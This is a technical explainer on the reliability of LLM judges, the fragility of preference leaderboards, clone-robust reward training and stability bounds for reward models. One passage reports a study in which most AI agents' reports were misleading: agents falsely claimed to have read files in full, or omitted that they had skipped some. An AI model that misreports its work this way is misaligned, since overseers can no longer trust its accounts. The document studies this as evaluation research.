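| Ayyagari | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compare an answer with a reference | 5% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Classify an agent's report | 3–4% |
| Ayyagari | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Compare an answer with a reference | 0.1–0.2% |

The estimate for Smyth and colleagues corresponds to an alpha of about 0.94, far above the 0.27 to 0.56 on MT-Bench.

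Clear criteria probably explain part of the difference. A program had already extracted the list of files the agent opened from the agent's records, so the judge only had to apply written definitions. A false claim, for example, meant the agent said it had read files in full when it had left at least one of them untouched. In 43 of the 69 cases without a unanimous verdict, the verdicts were split between a false claim and a failure to mention the gap, which was the least clear boundary. The study counts both as misleading, so its main result barely depended on which run the researchers used. The share of misleading reports was 80.4% in the original run and averaged 81.1% when they drew one of the eight verdicts at random for each case.

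Haldar and Hockenmaier's results also vary by task. When the same judges decided whether a summary was factually consistent with an article, alpha rose to between 0.33 and 0.79. When they rated summaries from 1 to 5, all three were unreliable on fluency, while Qwen3 and the DeepSeek model were much more consistent on coherence and factual accuracy.

A judge's measured repeatability also depends on how many of the comparisons are close. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 87.5% of Ayyagari's Arena-Hard comparisons got the same verdict in all ten runs. On the remaining 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. This disagreement rate was similar for all four judges in the study, at 34% to 40%, so the judges differed mainly in how many comparisons got mixed verdicts. A benchmark full of evenly matched answers, like the one in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, will make any judge look less stable.

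None of these studies changes the criteria while keeping the judge and cases the same, so we can't say how much of the stability comes from the task. Smyth and colleagues also used a more capable judge than the older studies did. Haiku's results show that a judge can be very consistent even on open-ended comparisons.

### Response order and prompt wording

Running a judge repeatedly with the responses in one order can make a position bias look like a settled verdict. Suppose a judge with no position bias would choose response A 55% of the time, a log-odds gap of 0.2, and that coming first adds 0.5 to a response's log-odds. The judge will then choose A 67% of the time when A comes first and 43% when it comes second. A majority of 101 runs would almost always choose A when A comes first, but would choose B 93% of the time when B comes first. Averaging A's rate over both orders gives 55%, which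 removes nearly all of the bias.

Ayyagari tested order on 80 Arena-Hard questions by swapping the two Gemini models' answers. The Haiku judge's flip rate was 2.9% in both orders, the Gemini judge's was 6.2% in one and 7.6% in the other, and the overall winner stayed the same. Order therefore had little effect on how noisy the judges were, but the flip rates don't measure how many individual verdicts changed when the answers were swapped. One of the two models was clearly stronger, so a modest position bias wouldn't have changed the winner. In the full study the reference answer always came first, so a preference for either position would have shifted every model's win rate.

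*The Coin Flip Judge?* shuffled the order between runs, so its flip rates combine order effects with random variation. Setting the temperature to zero cut the average share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper attributes the remaining flips to small variations in the provider's system, but some could be order effects if the order was still changing between runs.

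The paper also reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred response A on 21 of the 29 questions, and interprets this as a bias toward the first position. But it uses "A" both for the response shown first and for the one written by GPT-4o-mini. The judge may partly have been favoring its own writing, as the limitations section acknowledges.

To test the effect of wording, the study gave both judges a second set of instructions for ten of the questions. The majority verdict over 20 runs changed in 5 of the 20 cases. This probably overstates the effect of wording alone, because the new instructions also told the judge to work step by step, and the majority on a close question could change by chance even with identical instructions.

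### Replacing the judge

The two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* reached the same majority verdict on 22 of the 29 questions (76%). On three of the other seven, one judge called a tie while the other named a winner. Each majority came from 50 runs, so random variation explains little of the disagreement, except on the closest questions.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, compared variation between judges with variation between runs of the same judge while building a benchmark for German public administration. They ran GPT-4o mini ten times on 200 outputs for each task, at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. They also had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 each score a set of 200 outputs. The standard deviation between judges was two to four times the standard deviation between runs of GPT-4o mini. Alpha across the three judges ranged from 0.42 to 0.68,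 depending on what they were scoring.

Some judges are harsher than others, but the judges also disagreed about which outputs were better. The correlation between their rankings, which harshness alone wouldn't affect, was about as low as their agreement on scores.

In Ayyagari's study, changing the judge also reordered the ten models much more than rerunning the same judge did. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On Arena-Hard, the average tau between two runs of the same judge was 0.90 to 0.98. Between different judges, tau ranged from 0.87 for Gemini and Haiku to 0.42 for Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which put 13 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Even upgrading the judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 reversed about five pairs.

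Those Arena-Hard figures may overstate the disagreement, because a length limit cut off roughly 13% of the answers, and judges may differ in how they treat unfinished answers. On AlpacaEval 2, where this rarely happened, tau between judges ranged from 0.87 to 0.96.

Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings one might expect, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs, but only 8 held in every run of every judge. This is a strict test, since each additional judge is another chance to fail. Ten held in a majority of each judge's runs. In one of the other five, only Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges preferred the Qwen model. Gemini may have favored its own writing, though unfinished answers could also explain this.

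Evaluators sometimes have to replace a judge. During Ayyagari's study, the provider withdrew an older Gemini model that had been part of the plan.

### A hard case: judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers, before anyone can check the value of either idea. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

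People found the task difficult too. Ten researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, only 53% of a researcher's preferences matched those of others who had judged the same proposals. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only revised judgments that researchers were strongly confident in. For the final test, they also required a gap of at least two points between the proposals' scores. The 77% therefore applies to pairs where one researcher saw a clear difference, and agreement on an ordinary pair would be much lower.

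The other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%, within the range expected from guessing on 92 pairs. Fable 5's score is only slightly above that range, and if all 19 models guessed independently, the best would reach 60% nearly half the time. Two comparisons give some evidence that Fable 5's result is more than luck. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately.

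Newer models were not reliably better at this task. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, among the latest that Baig and colleagues tested, scored within the range expected from guessing.

Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one by up to 25 percentage points. They averaged over both orders, but the models most affected by order still tended to be the least accurate. A model that can barely distinguish the better proposal may be more easily influenced by the order of the two.

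A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. More time might raise their agreement, which would make the labels a better test of the models.

### Why voting leaves shared bias in place

Voting helps when a judge's errors vary from run to run. On the task of checking summaries for factual consistency, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that a majority of three runs was more accurate than the average single run:

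| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The researchers conclude that turning sampling off makes judges less accurate, but the drop was no larger than the standard deviation between single runs. The more important drawback is that a judge with one fixed answer can't benefit from voting across runs. Even with voting, Qwen3's majority verdict was wrong about 19% of the time, so three runs could not correct most of its errors.

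Voting can also make a biased judge wrong more often, even as its verdicts become more repeatable. Suppose a judge picks the worse of two answers in 70% of runs because that answer is longer. A majority vote over 11 runs will pick the worse answer 92% of the time.

Using several different judges removes biases that belong to only one of them, such as a preference for its own model's writing. It does much less for errors that the judges have in common. The design effect from the earlier chatbot example applies here too. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the average of J equally accurate judges is worth

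J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. At the average correlation of 0.42 that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found, three judges are worth 1.6 independent ones and nine are worth 2.1. No number of judges would be worth more than 2.4.

In one of Ayyagari's comparisons, the judges may have agreed partly because they shared a preference for longer answers. On AlpacaEval 2, all three judges with complete data ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter on average. On questions where each model's answer was close in length to the reference answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 preferred Opus 4.5. But those questions may also differ in other ways, and some longer answers may really be better.

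Language models also seem to share a bias on *TASTE*. Judges were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that inspired it, but the models often did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals written for the same question. There were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. If the bias is real, adding votes from more of these models would not have removed it. The researchers found it by comparing the models' choices with human judgments and reading the models' stated reasons.

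## How few votes does it take to change a preference ranking?

Removing the two most influential of 57,477 votes can change which chatbot ranks first on Chatbot Arena. Removing votes at random has much less effect. A ranking can be sensitive to targeted removals even when a new random sample would almost certainly give the same order. A ranking can also change when the list of models or responses grows, even if the same people keep the same preferences.

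### Two tests on 10,000 votes

Suppose users compare chatbots A and B 10,000 times, and A wins slightly more often. One way to test A's lead is to redraw the votes at random, as in a bootstrap, and count how often B comes out ahead. Another is to find the smallest number of votes that must be removed to put B ahead.

| Votes for A | Votes for B | Margin | Removals that put B ahead | Random redraws that put B ahead |
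|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,001 | 4,999 | 2 | 3 | 49% |
| 5,020 | 4,980 | 40 | 41 | 34% |
| 5,150 | 4,850 | 300 | 301 | 0.1% |

Removing one vote for A cuts its lead by one, so reversing the ranking takes one more removal than the margin. Redrawing all 10,000 votes typically moves the margin by about 100 votes in either direction, since the standard deviation is √10,000. A redraw therefore reverses a lead of 2 almost half the time, but almost never reverses a lead of 300.

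As votes accumulate, a smaller share of them can reverse a lead of the same statistical significance. A lead of 300 among 10,000 votes and a lead of 3,000 among a million are both three standard deviations, but reversing the first requires removing about 3% of the votes, and reversing the second only 0.3%. The share to remove is roughly the difference between the two win rates, and collecting more votes doesn't change that difference.

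Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed the removal test for economics and proved a general version of this result. Sensitivity to removals depends on the size of an effect relative to the noise in individual observations. Unlike the standard error, that noise doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, so a result can have a small standard error and still depend on very few observations. In data from one study of small loans in Mexico, they found that removing a single observation out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit.

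### How to find the votes that matter most

With many chatbots, each vote can affect the scores of models that weren't part of that comparison, so counting the margin is no longer enough. Trying every possible removal is also impractical. There are about 1.65 billion ways to choose just two votes from 57,477. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, adapted the economists' shortcut to Bradley-Terry rankings:

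1. Fit the model to all the votes, giving each a weight of 1. Removing a vote means setting its weight to 0.
2. Choose two chatbots whose order matters, such as the first and second, starting with the pair whose scores are closest.
3. For each vote, calculate how quickly the gap between the two scores changes as that vote's weight changes. This rate is the vote's influence.
4. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a limit such as 1% of the data.
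5. Refit the model exactly on the remaining votes and check whether the order has reversed. If it hasn't, try the next pair.

Steps 3 and 4 rely on the approximation

gap after removal ≈ original gap − sum of the removed votes' influences.

A vote's influence depends largely on how surprising its result was. Suppose the fitted model gives a strong chatbot a 95% chance of beating a weak one. A win differs from the prediction by 0.05 and a loss by 0.95, so removing a loss changes the scores about 19 times as much as removing a win.

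The check takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. The exact refit in step 5 ensures that every reversal it reports is real. But the check can miss fragile rankings, since the approximation treats each vote separately and some votes have a large effect only when removed together. The published counts are therefore upper limits on the number of votes needed to change a ranking.

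A follow-up study shows that a search for the fewest votes needed to change a ranking can return a number far above the true minimum. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) used a method similar to that of Huang and colleagues. They had to remove 179 votes to change first place on WebDev Arena, a site where people compare AI-built web pages, while Huang and colleagues had removed only 18. On the main Chatbot Arena data, they removed five votes instead of two. Small differences in how the two teams fitted the model could also explain part of these gaps.

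The follow-up also tested reversing votes, and reversing only three was enough to change the ranking on Chatbot Arena. In a head-to-head contest, reversing a vote changes the margin by two and removing it changes the margin by one, so we would expect to need about half as many reversals as removals.

### Results on real leaderboards

Huang and colleagues applied their check to several public datasets. The ranking in the last column allows for uncertainty by setting each model's rank to one plus the number of models whose bootstrap intervals lie entirely above its own.

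| Dataset | Judge | Comparisons | Removals that change first place | Removals with interval-based ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Human | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 75 |
| WebDev Arena | Human | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| Vision Arena | Human | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | Human | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| MT-bench | Human | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were both preview versions of GPT-4, which are now very old. In the two influential votes, the second-placed version lost to much weaker models. One user had asked how to package Python code and the other wanted C++ project ideas for a CV. When the researchers had GPT-5.1 compare the responses, it rated the losing answer clearly better both times. The voters may have been careless, or they may have wanted something simpler.

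Two votes are 0.003% of the 57,477 total, but most of those votes didn't involve either of the top two models. With 64 models, the average model was in about 1,800 comparisons. MT-bench had only six models, so its average was about 1,100. The difference between 2 and 92 removals therefore has little to do with how many votes each model received.

The researchers suggest that MT-bench may be more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Expertise can't be the whole explanation, since MT-bench was also fairly robust with an AI judge. It took removing 40 of the 2,400 comparisons to change the ranking. The gap between the leading models matters too. When the researchers deleted every Chatbot Arena comparison involving the second-placed model, changing first place took 38 removals. Deleting the second- to fifth-placed models raised that to 63.

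Close competition can make a ranking fragile even when every result is correct. Professional basketball results, unlike preference votes, don't depend on anyone's taste, yet removing 17 of 109,892 games changed which team ranked first.

Human and AI judgments showed no consistent difference. On Chatbot Arena, these were the removals needed to change which models made each group:

| Group | Human votes | AI verdicts |
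|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Top 3 | 29 | 24 |
| Top 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Top 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Top 20 | 1 | 2 |

On MT-bench, the AI-judged ranking was the more fragile. The test removes recorded verdicts without rerunning the judge, so it doesn't measure the run-to-run variation covered earlier.

Changing interval-based ranks usually required removing more votes, but these ranks were still sensitive. On Search Arena, they changed after fewer removals (25 instead of 61), which is possible because the researchers counted any model joining or leaving the group in first place as a change. Models share first place when their intervals overlap, so a model can join the group without overtaking the leader.

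Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter definition, requiring the lower-ranked model to end up ahead with no overlap between the two models' intervals. Meeting it took on average 13 times as many changes as reversing the scores alone. For example, swapping the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena took 19 removals instead of 2.

### What extreme fragility shows

To compare targeted with random removal, Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the comparisons at random, 100 times for each dataset. The leader stayed first in every trial on every dataset except Chatbot Arena with human votes, where it stayed first in 77% of trials. It stayed first in 97% of trials there when they removed only 0.1% of the comparisons.

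Removing 1% of votes at random makes the scores vary only about a tenth as much as redrawing all of them does, because the other 99% stay the same (√(0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.1). In the earlier example, A's lead of 40 votes would survive almost any random removal of 100 votes, but a full redraw would reverse it 34% of the time.

From this relationship, we can estimate that a full redraw on Chatbot Arena would swap the top two models about 47% of the time using the 77% figure, or 48% using the 97% figure. This assumes that the score gap varies normally and that only these two models compete for first place. The two models were practically tied, which a standard error for the gap between them would also have shown.

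The perfect results for the other datasets are also weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because zero reversals in 100 trials is compatible with a true reversal rate of up to about 3%. By the same calculation, a 3% rate would correspond to about 42% in a full redraw.

Extreme fragility shows that a small, non-random change in the data could alter the ranking. A filter might delete a few unusual votes, or one active user might not visit. The average Chatbot Arena user cast more than two votes. A bootstrap that resamples individual votes doesn't cover such changes. Broderick and colleagues recommend keeping fragile results but being more cautious about applying them to other populations.

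Removing a few votes can reverse a ranking even when those votes are correct and a random redraw would probably preserve the order. In the million-vote example, removing 0.3% of the votes reverses the order, though a random redraw almost never would. A ranking that survives such removals can still be wrong, because voters may share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

### Careless and arbitrary votes

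Bad votes usually aren't chosen to change the ranking as much as possible. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated users who click without reading by giving random labels to 10% of the same Chatbot Arena votes. Of the three models they tracked, one rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed in 21st place.

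Random labels pull every win rate toward 50%. A model that would win 60% of its comparisons wins 59% when a tenth of the labels are random. This shrinks the gaps between models but does little to favor one over another, so the five-place moves were probably chance reorderings of closely matched models. Randomizing a different 10% of the labels might have moved the three models in different directions. Together, these models appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, which also made their ranks easier to change.

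Zhao and colleagues distinguish these "apathetic" votes from "arbitrary" ones, where people try to judge well but the question has no clear best answer. They asked four computer science students to assess the reasoning, organization and other qualities of answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and could ask for clarification, but their chance-corrected agreement was still low, ranging from −0.12 to 0.27.

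Careless voters are hard to identify because disagreement is normal on such questions. The researchers suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with other users' rankings, since people tend to agree more about models than about individual answers. They also argue against treating arbitrary votes as noise. If two models answer open-ended questions equally well, split votes are the right result and should bring their scores closer together.

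### Changing what people compare

A ranking can also change when developers add or remove items. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, this would affect the other items' scores only through sampling error. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data moved 28 others, one by ten places. That also removed 6.2% of the votes, which could account for some of the movement. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) added copies of other models to real LMArena data and found that a model's rank shifted.

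The same problem affects reward models, because language models often generate several versions of the same answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a model's responses tend to cluster around a few main ideas, with differences in wording, order or length. The number of versions in each cluster depends on how developers sampled and filtered the responses, and may have little to do with what people prefer.

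Near-duplicates matter because of the Borda count result described earlier, which ties a response's score to its average win rate against the alternatives. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, demonstrate this with three responses and three types of annotator:

- 40% prefer a to b and b to c.
- 30% prefer c to a and a to b.
- 30% prefer b to c and c to a.

Each annotator usually follows these preferences but sometimes chooses the other response. Overall, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. The researchers then add an exact copy of c. These are the average win rates, counting a comparison of a response with itself or its copy as 50%:

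| Response | Before copying c | After copying c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 53% | 51% |
| b | 50% | 53% |
| c | 47% | 48% |

The copy adds another opponent that usually beats a and usually loses to b, so the highest reward moves from a to b. As in Shirali and colleagues' example, the change isn't due to sampling error. If all annotators shared the same underlying rewards, the copy would have almost no effect.

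Procaccia and colleagues call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a response similar enough to an existing one changes the learned rewards by as little as we like, and the new response gets nearly the same reward as the existing one. They prove that standard Bradley-Terry training with a small penalty on large scores is not robust in this sense.

Their solution is to give less weight to responses that closely resemble others in the dataset. They represent each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response. Training then multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses.

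Suppose a, b and c start with a weight of one-third each. After the copy, c and its duplicate have one-sixth each, and a's weighted average win rate is

(0.50 + 0.64)/3 + 0.45/6 + 0.45/6 = 0.53.

This is the same as before, and b's average also returns to 50%, so a gets the highest reward again.

When the new response is similar but not identical, the correction is only approximate. In one of the paper's examples, a response has a weight of 0.375 before a near-copy is added. Its weight then falls to 0.025 and the near-copy gets 0.395, so their combined weight rises slightly to 0.42. The change in combined weight gets smaller as the copy gets closer to the original.

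The researchers also tried the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who gave different weight to food, art and romance. With standard training, adding near-duplicates changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. With the weighted version, the average reward for each topic stayed roughly the same. The experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often it affects real reward models.

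Halpern and colleagues point out that the weighting also depends on how developers measure similarity. The guarantee assumes that annotators feel much the same about responses the measure rates as similar. But a measure based on general meaning might rate two medical answers as similar when they differ only in the recommended dose, even though one is dangerous.

Large new samples from the same language model wouldn't reveal an error caused by near-duplicates, because the mix of responses would stay about the same. To find it, developers could generate responses with a different language model, or merge similar responses and check whether the rewards change.

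## What does algorithmic stability theory guarantee?

Algorithmic stability theory guarantees that replacing any one comparison can change a reward model's predictions only slightly, if the model is simple and training penalizes large weights. This holds for every dataset of a given size. But the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful when a developer replaces a whole annotator, and deep reward models don't meet its assumptions. It also limits only how much a reward model changes between datasets, so a model that makes the same mistake every time can still satisfy it.

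### Uniform stability

The standard definition comes from Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*. In the version used here, a learning algorithm has uniform stability ε if

|loss on z after training on S − loss on z after training on S′| ≤ ε

for every dataset S, every dataset S′ that differs from S in one example, and every possible test example z. Bousquet and Elisseeff remove an example instead of replacing it. Replacing one changes the loss by at most twice as much, because it amounts to removing one example and adding another.

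This condition is strict because it must hold for the worst dataset, replacement and test example, even if they would almost never occur together.

Uniform stability matters because it limits overfitting. Developers can measure a model's loss on its training data, but they care about its expected loss, the average loss on new examples from the same source. Training loss is usually lower because training has fitted those examples. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, give a short proof that the average gap is at most ε. For comparisons, it works like this:

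1. Draw a dataset of n comparisons, plus one extra comparison z from the same source.
2. Train one model on the dataset, and another on the same dataset with z in place of one of its comparisons.
3. The model trained without z has never seen it, so its average loss on z is the expected loss.
4. The model trained with z has fitted it like any other training example, so its average loss on z is the average training loss.
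5. The two training sets differ in one comparison, so the two losses on z differ by at most ε.

If ε is 0.02 and the training loss averages 0.50, the loss on new comparisons averages at most 0.52. These are averages over many datasets, so the gap for any particular dataset could be larger.

### Replacing one comparison

For a linear Bradley-Terry model, we can work out ε directly. Suppose the reward is θ · φ(x, y), where φ is a fixed list of features, such as the output of a frozen language model, and θ is a list of weights. Let zᵢ be the features of the preferred response in comparison i minus those of the rejected one, so that the predicted log-odds are θ · zᵢ. Training minimizes

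average of −log σ(θ · zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The last term is an L2 penalty, which grows with the squared length of θ. Assume that no feature difference has a length above 1. The bound then follows in five steps:

1. The slope of −log σ is always between −1 and 0, so the gradient of the loss on one comparison has a length of at most 1.
2. Replacing one of n comparisons therefore changes the gradient of the average loss by at most 2/n.
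3. The old gradient was zero at the old optimum, so the new gradient there has a length of at most 2/n.
4. Because of the penalty, the gradient grows by at least λ for each unit of distance from the new optimum. The two optima are therefore at most 2/(λn) apart.
5. Feature differences have a length of at most 1, so no predicted log-odds can change by more than θ does.

The result is

largest change in any predicted log-odds = 2/(λn).

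With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, the log-odds can change by at most 0.02, enough to move a prediction from 50% to 50.5%. The loss changes by no more than the log-odds, so 0.02 is also a valid value of ε.

The bound also sets a minimum for the number of replacements needed to reverse the order of two responses. If the reward model scores one response 0.5 points above another, a developer would have to replace at least 25 comparisons to change which scores higher. The search for influential votes on Chatbot Arena gives the opposite limit, a number of changes that is enough to reverse a ranking.

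Most replacements have far less effect than the bound allows. Suppose all 10,000 comparisons involve the same feature difference and 60% favor the same response. Changing one vote from that response to the other moves the log-odds by about 0.0004, a fiftieth of the bound. The bound is larger because it also covers features that the comparisons barely test, where only the penalty keeps the weights from moving far.

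### Replacing one annotator

If the developer replaces an annotator who supplied 500 of the 10,000 comparisons, the limit becomes 500 × 0.02 = 10. The guarantee is then of no practical use, because it allows the log-odds to go from +5 to −5, which would change the predicted chance that people prefer a response from 99.3% to 0.7%.

If K annotators supply equal numbers of comparisons, each supplies n/K, and the limit for replacing one annotator is

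(n/K) × 2/(λn) = 2/(λK).

The number of comparisons cancels out, so collecting more from the same 20 people would leave the limit at 10. Lowering it to 0.5 would take 400 people. Standard errors followed a similar pattern in the earlier chatbot example.

One annotator's influence depends on who else judged similar pairs. If all 20 annotators judge the same kind of pair, replacing one who always chooses the first response with one who always chooses the second might lower the first response's share of the votes from 60% to 55%. This changes the log-odds by only about 0.2.

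Suppose one annotator judged all 500 pairs about medical questions, and those pairs differ by 1 on a feature that no other pair tests. If that person always prefers the cautious answer, the reward model learns a gap of 1.18 in favor of caution. If a replacement always prefers the other answer, the gap becomes −1.18, and the predicted preference for caution falls from 76% to 24%. The change is well within the limit of 10 but reverses the reward model's choice on every such pair. Giving each type of prompt to several annotators would reduce the risk.

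Another reason to treat the annotator as the unit is that comparisons by the same person aren't independent, and the proof that uniform stability limits overfitting assumes independent examples. *Query-Level Stability and Generalization in Learning to Rank* (Lan et al.) provides a precedent from search engines by defining loss and stability for whole queries. If we likewise treat each annotator's full set of comparisons as one example, the average gap between the loss on current annotators and the loss on new ones is at most 2/(λK). With 20 annotators, that limit is again 10.

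### Stability at the price of bias

A developer can make the guarantee as strong as they like by increasing λ, but the penalty also pulls every learned gap toward zero. The table below assumes 10,000 comparisons from 20 annotators. Every comparison has the same feature difference, of length 1, and a true gap of 2, so 88% of choices favor the better response.

| λ | Limit for one comparison | Limit for one annotator | Gap learned | Predicted preference |
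|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 100 | 1.98 | 88% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 10 | 1.84 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 1 | 1.17 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 58% |

By the time the limit on one annotator's effect is small, the reward model has lost most of what it could have learned. Bousquet and Elisseeff explain that an algorithm that is stable in this sense has to accept some training error instead of simply minimizing it.

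The penalty can change the order of responses because it doesn't shrink every gap by the same proportion. In practice, it shrinks the weights of rarely tested features most. Suppose λ is 0.01, and 99% of comparisons test relevance while 1% test safety. A one-point advantage in relevance has a true value of 1, and the model learns 0.95. The same advantage in safety has a true value of 2, but the model learns only 0.31. If one response is a point more relevant and another is a point safer, the model will score the more relevant one higher, although annotators would prefer the safer one. New datasets of the same kind would lead to the same mistake, so this is a shared error.

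### From the average dataset to a particular one

A developer usually has one dataset and wants to know how large its gap between training and expected loss could be. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ training loss + 2ε + (4nε + M) × √(log(1/δ)/(2n)),

where ε is the stability when an example is removed and M is the largest possible loss.

In the example with λ = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, ε for removal is 0.01 and M is about 11.8. At 95% confidence, the formula limits the gap to about 5.1. This limit is far too loose to be useful, since a reward model that gives every pair even odds has a loss of only 0.69. With the same λ, lowering the limit to 0.1 would take about 25 million comparisons.

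The formula works well only if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) argues that this rate is unrealistic for deep networks trained on a Bradley-Terry-style loss, and that the best rate one can generally justify is n^(−1/2). At that rate, the term with 4nε doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

### Rankings built from shared responses

So far, we have treated each comparison as a separate example. But some datasets contain a rating for each response, and developers make comparisons by pairing the responses. These pairs aren't independent, because an unusual rating for one response affects every pair that includes it.

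Agarwal and Niyogi (2009), in *Generalization Bounds for Ranking Algorithms via Algorithmic Stability*, extended the theory to this case. From n rated items they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so replacing one item changes n − 1 of them. That is a large number but only a share 2/n of the total, which is why the bound still shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the items are independent draws, the loss is convex with a slope of at most 1, and no item's features have a length above 1, replacing one item changes any score by at most

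8/(λn),

where the penalty is λ‖θ‖². For the bound on expected ranking error to be meaningful, they note, λ must be much larger than 1/√n. With 10,000 items, 1/√n is 0.01.

Agarwal and Niyogi also show that no useful guarantee of this kind is possible for the order of items. If replacing one training item can reverse a pair, the loss on that pair jumps from zero to its maximum. Only algorithms that produce the same ranking whatever the data avoid this. Agarwal and Niyogi therefore use a loss that changes gradually, which counts a pair as partly wrong unless the better item scores higher by a large enough margin.

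For the same reason, a bound on scores doesn't directly limit the flip rate. In the linear example, replacing one comparison can't flip any pair whose scores differ by more than 0.02. But if many pairs have smaller gaps, the bound allows all of them to flip.

### Stochastic gradient descent

The results so far assume that training finds the exact optimum. In practice, developers use stochastic gradient descent or a variant of it, which repeatedly picks one or a few examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. Hardt and colleagues analyzed this procedure by imagining two training runs that pick examples in the same order from datasets that differ in one example.

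At most steps, both runs use the same example. If the loss is convex and smooth (meaning its gradient changes gradually) and the steps are small enough, these updates don't push the runs further apart. On average, one step in n uses the example that differs, and it can separate the runs by at most twice the step size times L, the largest possible gradient. Adding up the steps gives

ε ≤ (2L²/n) × sum of the step sizes.

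This applies to the linear Bradley-Terry model without a penalty, where L is 1. One pass over 10,000 comparisons with a step size of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.02, the same bound that a penalty of λ = 0.01 gives. Each further pass adds another 0.02. Stopping early therefore has a similar effect to a penalty, and stopping too soon will also make the reward model underfit. If the loss is strongly convex, as it is with an L2 penalty, the bound stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts.

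Neural networks have non-convex losses, so even a step on the same example can move the two runs' parameters further apart. Hardt and colleagues use the fact that the runs are identical until they reach the example that differs, which usually takes many steps. If the step size at step t is at most c/t for some constant c, the steps are already small by then. Their bound also requires a limit, β, on how quickly the gradient can change.

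The bound is very sensitive to c × β. With 10,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and L and c both equal to 1, the bound for β = 1 is 0.03 after one pass and 0.09 after ten. For β = 9, the bound is 0.47 after one pass and 3.8 after ten, which exceeds the largest possible loss. Developers don't usually know β for a large network, and many use step sizes that shrink more slowly than c/t.

*Stability and Optimization Error of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Pairwise Learning* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2019) adapts these results to losses on pairs. Its algorithm compares each newly picked example with all earlier ones. An unusual example can therefore affect training both when the algorithm picks it and when later examples are compared with it, which doubles the bound for convex losses to (4L²/n) × the sum of the step sizes. The gap between training and expected loss can also be as large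 as 2ε, because a test pair contains two examples.

Shen and colleagues also prove that, for convex losses, the optimization error (how far training falls short of the lowest possible training loss) plus twice the stability bound is at least the worst-case error of the best possible estimator. That error is at least of order n^(−1/2), so an algorithm with a much smaller stability bound must fit some datasets poorly.

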